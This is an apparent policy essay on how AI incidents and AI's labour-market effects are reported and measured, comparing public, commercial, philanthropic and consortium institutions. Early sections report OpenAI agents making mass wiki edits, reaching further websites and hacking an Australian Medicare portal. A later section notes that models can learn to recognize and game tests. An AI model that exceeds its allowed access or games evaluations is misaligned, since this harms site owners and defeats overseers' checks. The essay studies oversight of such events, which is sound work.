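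OpenAI also left cases out. Outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that agents made to a German-language coding wiki from mid-May onward. OpenAI had learned of the problem weeks before Reuters reported it. The company said it had kept quiet because the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Leaving out repeats is reasonable on a page meant to teach other developers about kinds of failure, but such a page can't show how often a failure happens. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites.

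On September 16 OpenAI announced disclosure rules. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complicated cases, especially those that involve other organizations, can take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose may appeal to senior leaders, but no outsider makes the final decision.

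The breach of an Australian government website shows why that last category matters. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On September 10, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Government staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

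Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on September 24. He dated it to July 18, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), but the tabled documents and Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) date it to June. Australian officials said no personal information had been exposed and the files were not particularly sensitive.

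Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach, so without OpenAI's email it might never have appeared in any count. But OpenAI took about a month to pass on what it knew, and its new rules set no firm deadline for complicated cases involving a foreign government.

The laws in force would not have reliably filled these gaps. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI has signed the European code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki edits do not clearly fit either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency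 laws would not cover such events. California's definition largely supports him, since nobody died or was hurt, though lawyers could argue about the clause on deception. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that in November the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Readers can't use self-reported cases to compare companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) draws 21 of its 24 cases from Anthropic's published reports on its models and the other three from an OpenAI blog post. Those numbers mostly reflect which company published detailed accounts.

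### How American pilots report mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles Airport after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

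The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, started a safety reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976, and the FAA still funds it.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a description of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may call the person for details. NASA then returns the part of the form that carries the person's name, removes identifying details from the rest, and adds many of the reports to a public database. It reports urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them. Federal rules bar the FAA from using these reports for enforcement, except when they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who broke a rule by accident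 and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA has received more than two million reports.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven choices in designing such a system, including who reports, whether the law compels them and whether they stay anonymous. Aviation's separation of funder and operator could be the easiest feature to copy. A regulator could fund an office that collects reports but cannot fine anyone. Accepting reports from individuals would also help. An airline can't stop a pilot from writing to NASA, whereas OpenAI's reviewers and executives decide which of their employees' reports become public. If there had been an outside office, an engineer who thought the wiki edits mattered could have reported them to it.

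Confidentiality would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few companies that train the most capable models, so a detailed account of agents overrunning a website might identify the company and perhaps the team. The FAA's waiver also deals with the penalty pilots fear most, while an AI engineer is more likely to fear losing a job or breaking a confidentiality agreement. California's law protects some employees from retaliation when they report catastrophic dangers, but it does not give them an independent body like NASA to receive their reports.

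A reporting system like aviation's would not produce a rate of AI incidents, either. Even though the number of flights is known, NASA tells researchers not to use its reports to estimate how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. The reports are useful because they describe problems. The system does not replace compulsory reporting of accidents, which a separate agency investigates.

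### Two international panels

Two international groups review evidence on AI that others have collected. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent modern AI, to lead the report, and staff from Britain's AI Security Institute coordinate the work. About 100 experts contribute. About 30 countries, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominate representatives to a panel that comments on drafts. Bengio and the writers have the final say over the text, so governments can't remove findings they object to.

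The group published an interim report in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. The reports summarize research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, without recommending particular policies. Bengio also publishes his own opinions separately. Forlini reports that in a September 2026 essay, he argued that OpenAI's training had probably rewarded its agents for successful cheating. He is entitled to his view, and the size of the writing group offers some protection against it shaping the report, but readers who consider him an alarmist may trust the report less.

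The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader political base. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and the Secretary-General proposed 40 experts after an open call for candidates. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or employer. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American objection matters for evidence as well as diplomacy, because many of the companies that hold the records are American.

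The UN panel must produce one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The first was due at a meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's experts write and adopt the text themselves, whereas at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Government approval is slow and can weaken the wording, but it makes it harder for a government to disown the result.

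In *The world needs a global AI observatory*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed a body modeled on the IPCC whose members would nominate the contributors. It would also have kept a standard international database of incidents and a register of the most important AI systems. Neither existing panel has such a database or can require anyone to supply data, as the World Meteorological Organization requires its members to do. When they assess how often AI causes harm, they have to rely on the same news reports, company disclosures and published studies as everyone else.

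## The four models compared on independence, continuity and capture

Expert panels can review evidence on AI only after somebody has collected it, and every kind of body that might collect it has failed at similar work before. But the public, commercial, philanthropic and consortium models tend to fail in different ways, so one can sometimes make up for a weakness in another.

### Independence

Statistical agencies face little risk from the firms they survey but considerable risk from their own governments. BLS published weak jobs figures on schedule in August 2025, which is good evidence of its independence, and the president dismissed its commissioner the same day. Argentina's government replaced its agency's figures. Milder pressure is harder to spot. Keith Sonderling, the acting secretary whose department includes BLS, told Axios that "a lot of people don't trust BLS anymore" and blamed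 a downward revision of job growth under President Biden. Such remarks give households another reason to ignore the survey. Governments can also remove old figures. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the law on Data.gov, the federal catalogue of public data, covers how agencies add information but not whether they may remove it.

A company can publish numbers that a president dislikes. ADP's payroll records agreed with the jobs figures that Trump called rigged, and he could not dismiss ADP's economists. In AI, however, the companies with the best records also sell the product. OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange, launched in June 2026, shows what such a company will offer outsiders. Each project gets $25,000, another $7,500 a month for an assistant, and approved usage data under a confidentiality agreement, but never conversations. Researchers control the design and analysis,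 but they must share interim findings and publish through a review meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context" (OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders can judge whether a paper breaches someone's privacy, but there is no clear test for appropriate context, so OpenAI could use that requirement to delay an unwelcome result. ADP reviews Stanford's papers only for confidential information, which is a much safer condition.

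Universities have the best record on independence. Cavallo measured Argentine inflation from abroad while the government fined economists at home. He needed no one's permission because shops posted their prices online. Researchers who study AI and jobs often need permission from a payroll firm or an AI company to use its data. An economist who hopes for more data next year may soften harsh wording without readers knowing.

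Consortia can work well or very badly. Carmakers helped pay for a Health Effects Institute reanalysis that upheld the main evidence for limits on fine particles, and the institute's sponsors could not block its findings. The banks that manipulated Libor for their own benefit, however, had a large say in supervising the rate.

### Continuity

The public model is strongest on continuity. Americans can compare consumer prices across a century, and none of the private series covers a comparable span. The Health Effects Institute has lasted 46 years, but it produces studies rather than a monthly figure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* calls consistency over time arguably the most important reason to invest in federal surveys now.

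The federal record on AI, though, is poor so far. The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey has included questions about AI since 2018, but they have changed repeatedly. The American Economic Association's *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the changes. The 2018 and 2021 editions covered five technologies over the previous year, the 2019 and 2023 editions covered "processes and methods" over three years, and the 2020 and 2022 editions covered other things. The six editions therefore provide two pairs of roughly comparable answers but no trend.

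A question repeated unchanged can become less informative over time. At the end of 2000, 89 percent of American businesses with at least 100 employees used the internet for basic purposes such as email, but only 13 percent used it for anything more advanced, such as online sales, so asking whether a firm used the internet no longer told economists much. According to the association's account of a meeting of 40 economists and other experts, all businesses may soon say they use AI, because it comes built into ordinary software.

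Some important BLS surveys also lack express authorization in law, which makes them easier to drop, according to a summary of the AI DATA Act from Senator Mark Kelly's office (2026). The bill would expressly authorize them. Even without that authorization, the surveys have lasted longer than most grants.

Critics complain more about speed. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, describes federal labor data as fragmented, often late and hard to link, and notes that many questions about AI allow only yes-or-no answers. The complaint about speed is fair for adoption, which can change a great deal in a year, but weaker for productivity and the mix of occupations, where the American Economic Association expects effects to take years and considers fuller data worth the wait.

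Slow updates to official categories do more damage. The current classification of occupations has no code that refers to AI, and its replacement, due in 2028, will probably apply until 2037. A new kind of job that statisticians overlook in the 2028 revision could go uncounted for a decade.

### Capture

Capture leaves less evidence than a dismissal does. Public agencies can gradually lose independence by adopting other people's definitions. BLS's exposure categories, for example, already depend partly on how Anthropic and Microsoft label conversations, and nobody had to pressure BLS for that to happen. Lobbying is easier to see. The weather companies' bill to restrict free public forecasts, for example, died after pilots and senators objected.

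The owner of a commercial index controls it from the start, so outside capture matters less than whether the owner profits from a particular result. Ramp gains publicity from its adoption index whether the number rises or falls, so it has less reason to skew the result than a company that sells AI.

Foundations rarely dictate findings, but donors can decide which subjects economists study, and Anthropic's $200 million pledge is large enough to do so even if nobody intends it. Consortia are the most exposed to capture because the firms they measure also fund them. The Health Effects Institute could resist capture partly because the government usually paid about half of its budget.

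| Model | Who pays | Who holds the data | Typical way of failing | Safeguard that has worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Taxpayers | The agency, under confidentiality law | A government leans on the agency or lets its budget and surveys decline | Release dates fixed in advance, with officials' comments kept apart |
| Commercial | The company, from its main business | The company | The owner changes the method or stops sharing | Yearly adjustment to an official count, as ADP does |
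| Philanthropic | Foundations and donors | Often a company or government that lends them | The grant ends or the supplier withdraws | A public archive of data and definitions, as the COVID Tracking Project left |
| Consortium | Members, sometimes with a government | Members, or the researchers they fund | Members shade their answers or leave | Committees that sponsors don't appoint, with access to original records |

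### Five questions inside "who should run it"

Running a measurement system involves at least five jobs: defining the measure, holding the data, computing the figures, publishing them and checking them. For Stanford's charts of young workers, economists define the measure, partly with Anthropic's labels, then compute and publish the figures. ADP holds the payrolls, and nobody outside can check the figures against them. For Libor, a trade association defined the rate and published it punctually, and a data company did the arithmetic. The rate failed because the banks held the only evidence and nobody routinely checked it.

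A statistical agency should define the measure, after public comment and with advisers from business and labor. Brookings' *Counting AI* instead proposes an interagency task force to govern a Generative AI Intensity Index. AI companies already count tokens, the fragments of text their models process. Under the proposal, they would convert the counts to a common unit, remove anything that identifies a customer, and report totals by industry and region. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could set the technical rules. In the longer run, the national accounts would record AI investment and services separately.

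The index would be fast and would spare firms another questionnaire, but it could mislead. Suppose a company's customers give its model 1,000 tasks that take 10,000 tokens each, and a year later give it 2,000 tasks that take only 5,000 tokens each because the model is more efficient. Both years total 10 million tokens, so unless the conversion allowed for efficiency, the index would show no growth although use had doubled. The companies would also hold the records and compute the first totals, and the proposal describes standards and privacy rules but no audit. A task force could help by sorting out which agency does what, but a president can usually dissolve one, so it would be a poor permanent home for definitions.

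The "Super Intelligence" wording on the Census form shows that a president can influence a statistical agency's definitions too. The best protection is to let career staff approve changes and to run the old and new wordings together temporarily. A university might write a better question, but it can't get government agencies to use it. Whoever defines AI exposure should also meet the standards in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026). The paper objects to scores that come from simply asking a language model to rate occupations, and calls for outside evidence, methods that others can inspect, and regular retesting.

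Who should hold the raw data depends on the type of record. A statistical agency should hold survey replies and lists of businesses that buy AI, because the 2002 confidentiality law protects such records and the government already lets researchers use similar ones in secure centers. The OECD's *National statistical offices as emerging trusted intermediaries in data governance* examined 16 such offices and found that many now help others, sometimes private companies, share data.

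People confide things in chatbots that no government should keep on file, so the conversation records should stay with the companies, and approved researchers should study them there. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the digital rights group CDT, suggests two tools for this. A clean room lets researchers run calculations on the data without taking it away. Differential privacy adds a little random error to each total, so that a reader can't tell whether any one person's record is in it.

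Agency staff should compute and publish the main figure. Universities are better at inventing measures, as Kuznets showed with national income, but researchers get little credit for producing the same number every month for years. Companies could publish faster, but Anthropic's dashboard had no release calendar, so it went about twenty weeks without an update and missed no deadline. BLS publishes on a schedule, so everyone could see the gap when it failed to publish a price index for October 2025.

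Outsiders, preferably universities and nonprofits, should check the agency's work. An internal auditor, such as the one that reviews the New York Fed's SOFR rate, can catch careless staff but would have been little use in Argentina, where the government took over the statistics institute. A panel of outside economists is better, but it needs its own access to the records. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, which the Foundation for American Innovation published in December 2025, proposes a volunteer expert committee for the Labor Department's hub. Its members would analyze data that the hub had assembled, so they could question the interpretation more easily than the data.

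### Governing the measurement itself

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that measurement systems must themselves be governed. They start from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they will be judged begin to work toward the measure instead of the thing it stands for. AI makes this worse, because a model can learn to recognize a test and do well on it without anyone telling it to cheat. Harder tests only delay the problem. They therefore want periodic independent reviews, several evaluators with different incentives, sunset clauses that make a test invalid unless someone revalidates it, and a body whose main task is to evaluate the evaluations.

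Their best example is the Hubble telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a mirror that was misshapen by about two microns. Engineers had tested the mirror before launch with a badly calibrated instrument, and nobody had made an effective independent check.

The argument is mainly about tests of AI models and applies less directly to surveys, since a bakery, for example, gains nothing by gaming a Census question. The incentives change when money depends on the answer. *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, a December 2026 report from a task force run by the think tank SCSP and the chipmaker NVIDIA, recommends setting labor-market thresholds in advance and expanding support for workers once the figures cross them. An administration that did not want to pay for that support would then care a great deal about how BLS measured job losses, much as Congress came to care about the price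 index that set pensions.

AI statistics would also benefit from several evaluators with different incentives, but not from sunset clauses. If a test of AI models lapses, someone can write another, but a lapsed employment survey leaves a gap that nobody can fill later. A sunset clause would also let a hostile government end a series by not renewing it. BLS's practice of publishing old and new price indexes side by side deals with outdated methods without the risk of ending a series.

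### A statistical agency with legal access to company data

The New York Fed already gets the loan records behind SOFR under its supervisory powers. A similar law for AI would require the largest companies to give a statistical agency their lists of business customers and agreed usage totals. The SCSP task force prefers a partnership run by BLS, with data from industry, states and schools and shared access for researchers. NVIDIA and SCSP are both on the Department of Labor's list of founding partners for its hub, so they may prefer voluntary cooperation to a legal requirement. The Warner-Budd bill in the U.S. Senate is more favorable to companies because it bars them from submitting anything that their own policies promise to protect. A company could therefore keep data out by rewriting its privacy policy.

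Under a compulsory law, a company could not withdraw, though it could sue. The data would still miss some use, because a firm that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers leaves no record with an AI company. The design needs no grant, but Congress would have to fund it every year, and BLS is already short of staff.

A hostile government would do the most harm under this model, because it would control the only office with access to the data. The 2002 law protects companies' replies but does not oblige anyone to publish an unwelcome total.

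### A custodian governed by several parties

Companies often refuse to share data because the directors who make the final decision want guarantees that nobody will identify the firm, steal its data or infringe its intellectual property, according to the American Economic Association. Directors also worry that someone will trace an awkward finding back to them. The association suggests a research center that would hold companies' data securely under fixed rules and let more than one team study the same firm. The center's board could follow the Health Effects Institute's model, with members acceptable to government and companies, and preferably to unions, but those members should not choose the studies.

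A hostile government could stop funding a private center but could not dismiss its director. It might still demand the center's records, which the law protecting federal statistical data might not cover.

The greater danger is that companies stop sharing data. Social media companies and other online services have already cut back the tools researchers used to study them, according to the UK government's *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services*. Contracts could require a year's notice and let the center keep the data it already had. Such terms would have reduced the harm when ADP stopped sharing data with the Federal Reserve, but they could not force a company to renew.

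If the center depended on grants, it could close when one ended. An endowment would reduce that risk. At a spending rate of 4 percent a year, $200 million, the size of Anthropic's pledge, would provide $8 million annually. A company that gave the money once, to a fund it did not control, could not threaten to stop next year's payment. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers a similar arrangement for bodies that evaluate AI, in which a fund separates those who pay from those who evaluate.

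### Official figures with an independent rival

Cavallo's price index was convincing because it had closely matched official inflation in other countries, so the gap in Argentina was too large to be an ordinary difference in method. A rival series needs a similar track record before a crisis. For AI, a university could ask its own sample of firms the Census Bureau's questions and publish the usual gap between the two results every year. *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) recommends a broader version that combines surveys, job advertisements, usage statistics and administrative records and tests them against one another.

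A rival to the official survey protects against a hostile government only if it has its own data source. Yale's tracker relies on the government's household survey, so it would repeat any falsehood in that survey. The rival's managers should also keep a copy of their data abroad, out of the government's reach. If a company withdraws its data, the official survey continues, and so does a rival that conducts its own interviews.

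If its grant ended, the rival series would close, but the official figures would continue. Funders are most likely to lose interest when the official figures look sound and a second series seems wasteful. The free Argentine index ended after INDEC, the national statistics office, had recovered.

A second series also lets politicians choose between numbers. They can already do that because estimates of business adoption vary widely, and a second series that used the official definition would at least narrow the range.

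An official statistical series and a rival series should come first, because no president or company acting alone could stop both. The most useful addition would be a requirement that AI companies give statisticians their customer lists, which would let them compare hiring at firms that buy AI with hiring at firms that don't. A custodian for company data could come later, for research that needs conversations or other sensitive records.

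The shocks can also happen at the same time. Between August and October 2025, BLS lost its commissioner, the Federal Reserve lost access to ADP's records, and a government shutdown halted the official jobs reports. A university survey with an endowment and its own interviewers could have continued throughout.
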